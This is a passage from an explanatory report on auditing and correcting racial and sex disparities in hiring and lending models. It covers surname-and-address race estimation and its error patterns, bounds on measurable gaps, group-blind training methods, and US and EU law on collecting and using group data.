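P(r | s) is the share of people with the surname who belong to group r, and P(g | r) is the share of group r's members nationwide who live in the area. The denominator adds up the same product for every group, so that the probabilities total 100%. The following calculation uses invented figures for one applicant.

| | White | Black | Other |
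|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people with the surname | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Members of the group who live in the area | 1 in 100,000 | 6 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Product (times 100,000) | 0.5 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| Estimated probability | 17% | 80% | 3% |

Based on surname alone, the applicant is more likely to be white than Black, but adding the address makes Black the more likely of the two. Starting with the area's racial composition and then updating it by surname gives the same result. *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (2026) describes the method this way in a study of Los Angeles voters.

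BISG assumes that surname and address are unrelated among members of the same group, but Xin and colleagues point out that relatives with the same surname may live near each other. The method also needs a table of surnames by race. The US table covers about 90% of voters, according to *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026), which predicts race for the rest from how similar their surnames are to listed ones. Few other settings have such a table, so *ℓBISG* (2026) proposes a version that uses separate lists of names for each group.

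Even in the US, the estimates are often wrong about individuals. Xin and colleagues applied a version that also uses first names to 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated their race, and assigned each voter to the most likely group. This classified 91% of white voters correctly but only 65% of Black voters, and labelled 32% of Black voters as white.

The errors also differ by sex, because many women take their husband's surname. Dasanaike (2026), in *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, used records of more than 38 million voters in six states. The version with first names correctly classified 65% of Asian men but 55% of Asian women, and 86% of Hispanic men but 79% of Hispanic women. In North Carolina, Dasanaike looked up the earlier surnames of women who had changed their surname and lived with a man of another race who shared their new surname. Among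 these women, using the earlier surname raised the share classified correctly from 11% to 51% for Hispanic women and from 14% to 40% for Asian women.

### How the estimates distort a measured gap

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) shows that mistakes about individuals' group membership usually don't cancel out, even when an auditor only wants to compare selection rates.

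In their first example, a lender serves two neighbourhoods of 100 people each. The richer one has 70 members of group 1 and 30 of group 2, and the poorer one has 30 and 70. The lender approves everyone in the richer neighbourhood and nobody in the poorer one, so 70% of group 1 and 30% of group 2 get a loan, a true gap of 40 percentage points. An auditor who knows only addresses assigns each person to the most likely group, so everyone in the richer neighbourhood is counted as group 1 and everyone in the poorer one as group 2, and the auditor measures a gap of 100 points.

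The auditor has misclassified the 30 members of group 2 who got loans and the 30 members of group 1 who didn't.

In the second example, the lender favours group 2 within each neighbourhood.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richer neighbourhood | 70% of 70 people | 80% of 30 people | 73% |
| Poorer neighbourhood | 20% of 30 people | 30% of 70 people | 27% |
| Overall approval rate | 55% | 45% | 50% |

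The true gap is 10 points, but the auditor finds 73% − 27% = 46 points. The two figures differ this time because approval still varies between neighbourhoods and because, within each one, the misclassified people also have different approval rates from their neighbours.

Chen and colleagues propose counting each person in every group, weighted by the estimated probability that they belong to it. Everyone in the richer neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of a person in group 1 and 0.3 in group 2. This gives the correct gap of 40 points in the first example and a gap of 18 points in the second, which is closer but still too high.

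The weighted method is exact if decisions are unrelated to group among people with the same name, address or whatever else the estimate uses. Otherwise, it overstates the gap if members of group 2 do better than their neighbours, as in the second example, and understates it if they do worse.

Both errors appeared in about 17 million US mortgage applications for which the applicants' race was known. When race was estimated from addresses alone, assigning each applicant to a single group overstated the gaps in approval between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, and weighting understated them. The overstatement also depended heavily on the probability required to assign someone to a group. Raising it from 50% to 90% increased the overstatement, and it increased the share of people left out from 6.5% to 63%.

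An employer that audits its own model has an advantage over an outside auditor because it can estimate group membership from all the features that the model uses. People with the same features get the same decision whatever their group, so weighting each decision by the group probabilities gives the right selection rates. But the employer would need accurate group probabilities for those features, which census tables don't supply. Error rates are even harder to estimate, because people with the same features may have different chances of a good rating in the two groups.

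A newer method, BIRDiE, assumes instead that surname is unrelated to the outcome once race, place and other recorded characteristics are known. *ℓBISG* describes this assumption as more plausible in many cases. But Dasanaike found that it fails for Asian and Hispanic women who share the surname of a partner of another race, because they differ politically from other women of their own race. As a result, BIRDiE overstated the gender gap in party registration among Asian voters, nearly doubling it. Married surnames can also hide a gap. In a separate national study of turnout, correcting the surnames more than tripled the estimated gender gap among Asian voters.

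Xin and colleagues examined regressions, which auditors use to compare groups while holding other factors constant. They show that the estimate for each assigned group mixes the true figures for everyone placed in it. In North Carolina, this mixing alone would have shrunk the difference in monthly car insurance premiums between Black and white voters from $2.66 to $1.71, but the regression on estimated race gave $3.42. The errors in estimated race varied with the racial composition and wealth of the ZIP code, and premiums vary by ZIP code too. After controlling for age, sex, local income, poverty and unemployment, the estimated difference was still higher with estimated race ($2.27) than with stated race ($1.74).

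*STRATA* (2025) cites a study of small-business lending in which such errors biased the measured approval gap by up to 43%. Better estimates of race should reduce this bias, but their overall accuracy doesn't reliably predict by how much. An auditor needs to know whether the errors are related to the outcome, which is difficult to check without data on some people whose group is known.

### The range of gaps that the data allow

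An auditor can calculate every gap that is consistent with the data instead of a single estimate. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) starts with two datasets. One contains decisions and proxies, such as addresses, and the other contains proxies and group membership. Individuals can't be matched across the two.

In the second lending example, the auditor knows that 70 of the 100 people in the richer neighbourhood belong to group 1 and that 73 of the 100 got loans. The other 27 were rejected, so at least 70 − 27 = 43 members of group 1 got loans, and at most all 70 did. In the poorer neighbourhood, which has 30 members of group 1 and 27 loans, between 0 and 27 members of group 1 got loans. Across both neighbourhoods, between 43 and 97 of the 100 members of group 1 got loans. Group 2 got the rest of the 100 loans,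 which is between 3 and 57.

The gap could be anywhere from 14 points in favour of group 2 to 94 points in favour of group 1, and more data of the same kind won't narrow this range. In the first lending example, the gap is exactly 40 points because the neighbourhood determines who gets a loan. Kallus and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, the gap can be known exactly only when the proxies fully determine either the group or the outcome.

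They calculated such ranges for mortgage applications, using county, income or both as proxies. All the ranges were wide and included zero, and adding income to county barely narrowed them. The data had no surnames, so this isn't a test of BISG itself. The ranges were more useful for a model that recommended high or low doses of warfarin, which prevents blood clots. The proxies in that case included genetic variants that strongly predict both race and the right dose. Even while treating race as unknown, the researchers could tell that the model had a lower true positive rate for Asian patients than for the others. An employer with only names and addresses is probably closer to the mortgage case.

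### Adjusting decisions with estimated groups

An employer may want to correct a gap as well as measure it. Suppose it applies a lower threshold to anyone it estimates to be in group 2. In the original example, the true positive rates were 80% for group 1 and 70% for group 2, and the lower threshold raised group 2's rate to 80%. Suppose also that group 1's rate at the lower threshold is 88%, that the estimates are right for 80% of each group, and that their errors are unrelated to scores and outcomes.

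| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate if the estimate is right (80% of people) | 80% | 80% |
| True positive rate if the estimate is wrong (20% of people) | 88% | 70% |
| True positive rate overall | 81.6% | 78.0% |

The gap falls from 10 points to 3.6. It doesn't reach zero because a fifth of group 2 still faces the higher threshold and a fifth of group 1 gets the lower one. The employer would also have to know how far to lower the threshold. If it measured the original gap with the same estimates, it would find only 5.8 points, because each estimated group includes members of the other group. It would then probably lower the threshold too little.

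The result depends on the errors being unrelated to the scores. The choice of threshold matters only for borderline people, those whom the lower threshold accepts and the higher one rejects. They make up 8% of the well-rated people in group 1 and 10% in group 2. If e is the share of these borderline people whose group the employer gets wrong, the true positive rates are 80 + 8e in group 1 and 70 + 10(1 − e) in group 2, and the gap is

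18e percentage points.

With e at 20%, the remaining gap is the 3.6 points above. With e at 50%, it is 9 points, so the correction achieves almost nothing, and with e above 56%, the correction makes the gap larger than it was. Even then, the estimate of group membership could be right for 80% of each group overall. This could happen if the score reflects the schools and jobs available in an area, because the borderline members of each group might then live mostly among the other group, where an estimate based on addresses is most likely to be wrong.

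Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019), in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, study an easier case. The employer estimates groups only in the old records, to fit the adjustment for equalized odds, and knows each new applicant's true group. This would suit an employer that has just begun to ask for sex and ethnicity on its application form. They prove that the adjustment can't increase either the gap in true positive rates or the gap in false positive rates if two conditions hold:

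1. Among people with the same true group and the same label, the estimated group is unrelated to the model's decision.
2. For each label, the error rates of the estimate in the two groups add up to no more than 100%, and neither is itself 100%.

The second condition is easy to meet, because an estimate that is wrong for 20% of each group gives a total of 40%. The independence condition is harder to meet, and even a moderate violation can leave a larger gap than before. The paper suggests that independence very plausibly holds when race is predicted from surnames and creditworthiness from income. Dasanaike's findings make that seem optimistic, because women who marry across racial lines may differ from others in income as well as in politics.

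The researchers also tested a poor estimate of people's sex, based on personality scores, that was wrong 40% of the time. For a model that predicted amphetamine use, the adjustment reduced the gap in true positive rates from 8.5 to 7.6 points and the gap in false positive rates from 10.6 to 6.5. Accuracy fell less than with people's real sex, because errors in the estimate make the model look fairer and so the adjustment changes less. But when the researchers limited the errors in group membership to people whose outcomes the model predicted wrongly, the gaps on census income data grew sharply even at moderate error rates.

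### Objections to guessing people's race or sex

An audit needs only totals, so a wrong guess about one person has little effect on that person. If the employer uses the guess to choose an applicant's threshold, the mistake can keep them from being hired. In the example, a fifth of group 2 gets no help because their names or addresses suggest group 1. When the groups are racial, these may be people who married into another group or moved to a different area. An applicant could not easily find out about the mistake.

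Someone who chose not to state their race may also object to an employer estimating it without their consent, even to help them. A file of estimated races can leak or be used for other purposes, as a file of stated races can, but the people in it can't correct entries they don't know about. The estimates also force people into the census table's categories. These objections seem much stronger when the estimates are used to make decisions about individuals than when they are used for an audit and then deleted.

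### Training without any group data

Some training methods avoid guessing group membership by protecting whichever people the model serves worst. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) examines services such as speech recognition, which may work badly for people with a minority accent. If those people stop using the service, the next version has even less data on them and works even worse for them.

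Their method, distributionally robust optimization, replaces the average loss with the worst average loss over all populations that differ from the training data by a limited amount. In practice, training minimizes the average of

max(0, loss − η)²,

where η is a cutoff. With η = 0.8, people with losses of 0.2, 0.9 and 1.5 contribute 0, 0.01 and 0.49. The model ignores the person it already serves well, and the worst-served person counts 49 times as much as the middle one. If the developer sets the limit for groups of at least, say, 20% of the population, the quantity that the method minimizes is an upper bound on the average loss of every such group, whoever belongs to it.

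Hashimoto and colleagues tested this on a system that suggests the next word in a tweet. Users who were asked to type tweets in African-American English rated the system 4.0 out of 5 when it was trained this way, compared with 3.7 when it was trained the ordinary way, and the share willing to keep using it rose from 70% to 85%. Satisfaction fell slightly among users typing tweets in standard American English.

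The method cannot distinguish a disadvantaged group from a collection of unusual individuals. In *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020) try to solve this with a second model, the adversary. The adversary uses people's features and labels to find regions where the main model makes large errors, and gives the people there more weight. The main model then trains on the weighted data, and the two models take turns training. Everyone keeps a weight of at least 1. Because the adversary is a simple model, it can pick out only errors that follow a pattern in the features and labels. Errors that affect a particular group would follow such a pattern if the features reveal the group.

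The researchers measured results by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random person with a positive label above a random person with a negative one. These figures are for the worst-off group in each dataset, and the researchers used race and sex only for evaluation.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Robust optimization | Adversarial reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.867 | 0.843 | 0.881 |
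| Law school admissions | 0.790 | 0.638 | 0.798 |
| COMPAS | 0.674 | 0.572 | 0.658 |

Adversarial reweighting brought small gains on two datasets and a small loss on the third, where the features were less predictive of race. Robust optimization did worse than ordinary training on all three. Tuning it for overall AUC helped, but it still did worse than ordinary training on the law school and COMPAS data.

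Neither method aims at parity. Both rate a model that is 95% accurate for one group and 86% for the other above one that is 85% accurate for both, because the worst-off group does better. That may be the right choice in medicine or face recognition, but it is less useful to the employer in the example. The employer's model is about equally accurate for both groups, so methods that identify badly served people by their high error rate would correct almost nothing. Hashimoto and colleagues call their own method unsuitable for loans, criminal justice and admissions, because the people it protects may not belong to the groups that have suffered discrimination.

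Both methods go wrong when the labels are wrong. If the model selects good workers whom harsh supervisors underrated, training counts those correct decisions as errors and gives them extra weight, which pushes the model towards the supervisors' prejudice. Lahoti and colleagues tested random label errors on the census data, with robust optimization set to protect groups of at least 20%. The two methods did about equally well until more than 20% of the labels were wrong, and then robust optimization became much worse. But when supervisors are harsh on one group, their errors follow a pattern rather than being random, so the adversary may well find those errors and increase their weight.

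### Asking some people, or letting someone else ask

An employer that wants to know about named groups will eventually need some people, though not everyone, to say which group they belong to. Chen and colleagues note that US lenders may invite applicants to identify themselves voluntarily, on the understanding that the answer won't affect the application. Hsu and colleagues found in their benchmark that even a modest set of such records can help with tuning.

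The number of volunteers needed depends on the question. With 200 well-rated volunteers from each group and true positive rates of 80% and 70%, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 2 to 18 points. That sample is just large enough to show that a gap exists, but too small to show whether it is serious. The same volunteers can be used to check how often name-based estimates of group membership are wrong for borderline applicants, which determines whether group thresholds based on those estimates would help or harm.

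The applicants who answer a voluntary survey may not be typical of all applicants. Kallus and colleagues mention that patients are reluctant to state their race because they fear discrimination, and applicants have at least as much reason to worry. If the people who trust the employer least don't answer, the survey may miss the people the employer treats worst. The employer can compare the scores and selection rates of people who answered and people who didn't, though similar figures wouldn't prove that the two sets of people are alike.

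More applicants might disclose their group membership if a trusted third party collected it. The third party would receive the decisions and ratings from the employer and return only the rates for each group. Lahoti and colleagues describe research that also trains the model this way. One approach is secure multi-party computation, in which organisations calculate a joint result on encrypted data without seeing each other's records. Another is differential privacy, which adds random noise so that the result reveals very little about any one person. The noise distorts results most for small groups, which are often the ones an audit is about.

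Anyone who holds group data has duties. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends deciding, before collection starts, what the data are for, who can access them, how long to keep them and how far to anonymize them. It also warns that an audit of current applicants can't detect the exclusion of people who never applied. If members of group 2 rarely hear about the vacancies, the employer could miss the problem even if it knew every applicant's group, so it also needs to look at how it recruits.

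## When does the law allow group membership to be collected or used?

An employer that knows its applicants' race or sex can keep the information for an audit, use it to train or tune the screening model, or include it in the model's input when scoring applicants. The law treats these uses differently, and fairness mechanisms differ in which ones they need. The table shows the law for race and ethnic origin as of December 2026.

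| | Mechanisms that depend on it | US hiring | US lending | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting it | All except methods that train without groups | Generally legal | Required for most mortgages, mostly illegal for other consumer credit | Illegal unless an exception applies |
| Using it to train, tune or audit | Relabelling, reweighing, penalties, adversarial training, reductions, group-blind corrections | Audits legal, training disputed | Audits legal, training disputed | Legal for finding and correcting bias, under strict conditions |
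| Using it to decide about a person | Group thresholds, feature repair, separate calibration | Illegal for employment tests | Illegal, with few exceptions | Illegal apart from narrow forms of positive action |

### Treatment and impact in US employment law

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that harms one group more than another without sufficient justification. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high school diploma and test scores that excluded far more Black workers and had no proven link to job performance. The workers didn't have to prove that the company meant to exclude them.

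Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers employment, and Congress added disparate impact to its text in 1991. The applicant must first show that a practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer does so, the applicant can win by identifying an alternative with less disparate impact that the employer refuses to adopt.

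The employer in the example fails the four-fifths test, so it may well have to defend its model. That defence will be weak if the only evidence that the model predicts job performance is biased supervisor ratings.

Section 703(l) of Title VII, which Congress added in 1991, bars employers from adjusting scores on employment-related tests, using different cutoffs or otherwise altering the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Employers therefore can't use the obvious remedy, a lower threshold for group 2, when the groups are defined by race or sex. Randomly accepting some rejected people from one group, as the equalized odds adjustment does, would also alter the results.

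The ban was a response to "race norming". In the 1980s, public employment offices ranked people who took a general aptitude test against others of their own racial group and reported the percentile to employers. Feature repair does essentially the same thing when it replaces a test score with a value based on a person's rank within their group.

The statute doesn't specify whether a machine learning score counts as a test. A scored questionnaire probably does, but a ranking of CVs is less clear. Even if a CV ranking isn't a test, the general ban on disparate treatment would probably prohibit separate thresholds for each group.

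The law is more flexible about age. Section 703(l) doesn't cover it, and in *General Dynamics v. Cline* (2004) the Supreme Court held that the federal age discrimination statute doesn't stop an employer from favouring older workers over younger ones. Federal law may therefore allow a lower threshold for applicants over 40, even though it doesn't allow one for women.

### When an employer can change a test

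In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven found a racial disparity in the results of its promotion exams for firefighters. On the lieutenant exam, 58.1% of white candidates passed, compared with 31.6% of Black candidates and 20% of Hispanic candidates, and all ten people eligible for immediate promotion were white. The city feared a disparate impact lawsuit and threw out the results. The firefighters who had done well sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them, five to four.

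The Court treated the decision to discard the results as disparate treatment because the city based it on the successful candidates' race. An employer may do this only if it has a strong basis in evidence for believing that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. Besides the gap in pass rates, the city needed strong evidence that the exams were not job related or that it had refused an equally valid alternative with less disparate impact.

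But the majority also said that Title VII lets an employer consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. An employer that audits a model on old records and changes it before scoring anyone is therefore in a much better legal position than one that scores this year's applicants, dislikes the result and rescores them. The hiring vendors that Raghavan and colleagues studied adjusted their models before using them on real applicants.

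Supreme Court decisions from 1979 and 1987 let employers give some weight to race or sex under temporary plans to correct a manifest imbalance in traditionally segregated jobs. Relying on them to justify a separate cutoff would be risky, because section 703(l) addresses cutoffs directly and the Court ruled against race-conscious college admissions in 2023.

Title VII does not generally ban employers from asking applicants for their race or sex. However, a question on the form that recruiters read can become evidence of discrimination, so employers usually collect the answers separately.

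### Lenders face stricter rules on asking

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 bans discrimination in lending. Regulation B, which implements it, generally forbids lenders from asking about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. A credit card company that wants to compare its approval rates by race therefore usually has to estimate race from names and addresses.

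For home loans, by contrast, Regulation B and the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act require most lenders to ask for race, ethnicity and sex. If someone who applies in person declines to answer, the lender must record this information based on the applicant's appearance or surname. Mortgage lenders can therefore audit their models with mostly self-reported data, but they can't consider race or sex when they decide on a loan.

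The law makes two smaller exceptions for lenders. A lender may ask about group membership for a self-test, a study designed to check its own compliance, and can keep the results confidential if it corrects any likely violations. This protection doesn't cover an ordinary analysis of existing loan files. Lenders may also use age as an input in a statistically sound scoring system, as long as being elderly never counts against an applicant.

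Section 1071 of the Dodd-Frank Act requires lenders to ask small-business loan applicants for the owners' race, ethnicity and sex, so that the data can be used in audits. The owners may refuse to answer, and where feasible the lender must hide the answers from the staff who decide on the loan.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for Regulation B, has since reduced what lenders must report. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, a rule issued on 1 May 2026 removed prices, reasons for denial and detailed subcategories of race and ethnicity from the reporting requirements, with a compliance date of 1 January 2028. An auditor will still be able to compare approval rates, but will find it harder to tell whether approved borrowers in one group pay more.

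### The federal retreat from disparate impact

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". An executive order can't repeal a statute, so applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII. But the order can change what agencies enforce and how they interpret laws that are less explicit about disparate impact.

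ECOA is less explicit. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on 22 April 2026, removed the "effects test", which had been in Regulation B since 1977, and stated that ECOA does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The rule was due to take effect on 21 July, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*.

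The CFPB's main argument is that ECOA lacks the kind of wording in which the Supreme Court has found disparate-impact liability. The statutes in those cases refer to the consequences of an action, such as practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker, while ECOA only forbids discrimination "on the basis of" a characteristic. The old test relied on committee reports from the 1970s, including one in which a Senate committee said courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices.

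Opponents replied that Congress took "on the basis of" from *Griggs*, and that courts setting punitive damages under ECOA must consider how far a violation was intentional, which suggests that some violations are not. They also noted that in 2015 the Supreme Court found disparate-impact liability in a section of the Fair Housing Act that has no wording about effects. The CFPB answered that closely connected provisions of that Act show that Congress was concerned with effects, and that nothing in ECOA shows this. The agency received about 64,500 comments, and a majority opposed the change.

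The CFPB also worried that the old test pushed lenders to consider race when designing their policies. This objection applies to fairness mechanisms, since a lender that trains a model to narrow a racial gap is considering race. Opponents said that the CFPB had given no examples of the problem, and that credit differs from college admissions because approving one borrower doesn't take a place from another.

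The rule also restricts special purpose credit programs, which were the main legal way for a lender to consider group membership in a decision. ECOA allows these programs for people who would otherwise probably be denied credit or get worse terms. Under the old rule, a for-profit lender could require participants to have a characteristic in common, such as race or sex, and could ask about it. The new rule bars for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex in this way. In June the CFPB also withdrew its earlier guidance on these programs (PYMNTS, *CFPB Revokes Lending Guidance for Disadvantaged Borrowers*, 2026).

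The law firm Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that lenders remain liable for disparate treatment, including when they use neutral criteria as proxies. Mortgage lenders also still face disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. Some lenders therefore asked the CFPB to confirm that they could keep using estimates of race to check their own decisions.

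The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026). The CFPB's reading of ECOA is being challenged in court. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes a lawsuit that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups filed on 29 October. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* calls it the second against the rule. If the plaintiffs win, lenders could face the effects test again, so it would be unwise to stop auditing.

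### States that pull the other way

Some states have strengthened their rules on disparate impact. New Jersey adopted a rule that spells out disparate-impact liability under its own discrimination law. The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike it down, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The argument is strongest if lenders can narrow a gap between groups only by using race in decisions, and weaker if they can find a better label or drop a feature that adds little accuracy.

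An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 forbids employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups. It also bans using ZIP codes as a proxy for those groups, so it could restrict a group-blind correction that relies on where people live, even if the correction is meant to help a disadvantaged group.

New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit, which compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. Under the city's guidance, auditors may not infer people's groups, for example from their surnames. An employer that has never recorded group membership would therefore need to ask its applicants or use test data from elsewhere.

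### Collecting ethnic data in the European Union

In the EU, Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. These categories include racial or ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. An employer can therefore audit its model for differences between men and women under the GDPR's ordinary rules, but needs an exception to audit it for differences between ethnic groups.

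Estimating ethnicity from names probably falls under Article 9 too, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that the article also covers data that indirectly reveal a sensitive characteristic. Explicit consent is one exception to the ban, but data protection authorities doubt that job applicants can freely refuse an employer. Another exception allows processing for reasons of substantial public interest, but it needs a basis in EU or national law.

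Article 10(5) of the AI Act of 2024 supplied such a basis, but only for providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems. These include systems used for hiring and credit scoring. An employer that licensed a screening tool, a "deployer" in the Act's terms, couldn't rely on this article to check the tool for ethnic bias among its own applicants.

The European Commission proposed widening the permission in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify digital rules. The National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection bodies accepted the wider permission but asked lawmakers to allow such processing only where strictly necessary. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the final agreement restored that standard, and IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* reports that the law entered into force on 27 July 2026.

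The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) deleted Article 10(5) and inserted a new Article 4a. Providers of high-risk systems keep their permission, and deployers of those systems now have one too, as do providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. Anyone who relies on it must meet these conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective for finding and correcting the bias.
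2. Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
3. Only authorised people have access, and the organisation controls and documents that access.
4. No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
5. The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
6. Its records explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

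For systems that are not high-risk, and for all deployers, the bias must also be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The article permits but does not require them to look for bias.

These conditions suit mechanisms that need group membership only for training, tuning or an audit. A developer can reweight the records or train the model with a fairness penalty, check the result and then delete the ethnicity data. Group-specific thresholds fit the conditions poorly because the employer would need every new applicant's ethnicity for as long as it used the system. The fourth condition may also make it harder to have a trusted third party collect the data.

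The permission applies before the main obligations do. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Omnibus moved the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. According to the regulation's recitals, providers should already be able to use sensitive data to prepare. The GDPR could still change. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that on 21 October 2026 the member states agreed on their negotiating position for a separate data omnibus, which would make it easier to train AI on personal data.

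### Positive action in Europe

Permission to process ethnic data doesn't include permission to favour anyone. EU equality law distinguishes direct discrimination, which is less favourable treatment because of a protected characteristic, from indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage. An employer can justify indirect discrimination by showing that the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Direct discrimination is illegal unless a specific exception applies, even when the characteristic is an accurate statistical predictor. In 2011 the Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different prices.

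Positive action, meaning measures that help an under-represented or disadvantaged group, is one exception. The Court set its limits for hiring and promotion in a series of cases about women:

| Case | Policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Kalanke* (1995) | Automatic priority for equally qualified women | Illegal |
| *Marschall* (1997) | The same priority, unless reasons specific to a male candidate favour him | Legal, with an objective assessment of every candidate |
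| *Badeck* (2000) | Guaranteed interviews for qualified women, among other measures | Legal |
| *Abrahamsson* (2000) | Preference for a sufficiently qualified woman over a better-qualified man | Illegal |

If the score measures merit, a lower threshold for women looks like the policy in *Abrahamsson*, because it automatically selects some women over men with higher scores. The employer could argue that the scores underrate women and that the women it favours are as well qualified as the men, but it would need evidence of label bias. A lower threshold for interviews may be easier to defend after *Badeck*, since nobody gets or loses a job at that stage.

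Article 22 of the GDPR adds a further limit on important decisions made without meaningful human involvement. These decisions can't be based on special categories of data unless the person has given explicit consent or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. Both exceptions require suitable safeguards.

UK law separates monitoring from decisions even more clearly. The Data Protection Act 2018 lets organisations process data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equality of opportunity, but not to take measures or make decisions about a particular person. In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 lets an employer prefer a candidate from a disadvantaged or under-represented group only case by case, and only if that candidate is as qualified as the other candidate.

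Employers can't create ties between candidates by setting a low pass mark. Cheshire Police treated all 127 candidates who passed an interview as equally qualified and then gave preference to under-represented groups. In 2019 an employment tribunal ruled in favour of a rejected white, heterosexual man because the candidates were not equally qualified. An employer that uses a screening model to rank people has even less basis for treating everyone above a threshold as equally qualified.

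### Is it legal to train with group data and decide without it?

No US appeals court seems to have ruled on whether it is disparate treatment to train a model with group data and then make decisions without that data, as most in-processing mechanisms do.

The argument for legality is that the finished model gives two applicants with identical features the same score whatever their race, so nobody's own race changes their result. Section 703(l) forbids different cutoffs and altered results, but the employer uses one cutoff and changes the model before there are any results. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that this resembles the advance design that *Ricci* allows. Under disparate impact law, employers are also expected to adopt less harmful alternatives, which they can't identify without comparing groups.

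The legal scholar Pauline Kim argues more broadly in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that taking race into account to correct a bias doesn't necessarily discriminate against white people. Her reasoning is that developers make many choices when they build a model, so the first version is not a neutral measure of merit, and the people it favours are not entitled to have it used. She thinks courts should first ask whether a particular method discriminates at all, and only then whether it qualifies as affirmative action, which is much harder to justify.

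The opposing argument is based on why the model has the weights it does. In the earlier example, the group-blind rule set a higher threshold for applicants who listed a hobby that revealed group membership but didn't predict performance. A rejected applicant could argue that the employer penalised the hobby because people in group 1 tend to have it, which would make the hobby a proxy for race. The training code would be good evidence of intent, since it would contain a penalty for the gap between racial groups.

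Recent developments have strengthened this argument. When the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in 2023, it warned universities not to pursue the same result by indirect means. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), it held that members of majority groups don't have to meet a higher standard of proof in Title VII cases. In July 2025 the Justice Department warned recipients of federal funds against choosing neutral criteria as substitutes for race or sex. That guidance isn't binding, but it indicates which practices the department may investigate.

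The closest court decision on selection went the other way, though it concerned a public school and the Constitution. A selective high school in Virginia dropped its entrance exam and reserved places for the top students at each middle school, partly to increase diversity. Asian American students' share of offers fell from 73% to 54%. A federal appeals court upheld the policy in 2023. It found no disparate impact on Asian American applicants, whose success rate was still above average, and no intent to discriminate against them. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024.

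A mechanism's legal risk probably depends on what it changes. Replacing a biased label is the safest correction, because the employer can defend the new label as a better measure of the job and needs group data only to find the problem. Choosing the model with the smallest gap among several equally accurate ones also seems fairly safe. A strong parity penalty that gives weight to features unrelated to the job is the hardest to defend. Limiting the model to job-related features would reduce that risk but make the model somewhat less accurate.

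This approach is less legally doubtful in the EU. Article 4a expressly allows organisations to use sensitive data to correct bias as well as detect it, which would make little sense if every such correction were illegal. Equality law still applies, so a rejected applicant could complain about the finished model. But if the model uses ordinary features, a court would probably treat it as possible indirect discrimination, which the employer can justify if the correction is proportionate. Using a feature that is inseparable from a protected characteristic, as pregnancy is from sex, would count as direct discrimination.

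## What do experiments comparing the mechanisms show?

An employer that can use several mechanisms will want the one that closes a gap with the least loss of accuracy. Experiments have produced different results over the years, partly because researchers changed how they compared the mechanisms.

### No winner in the early comparisons

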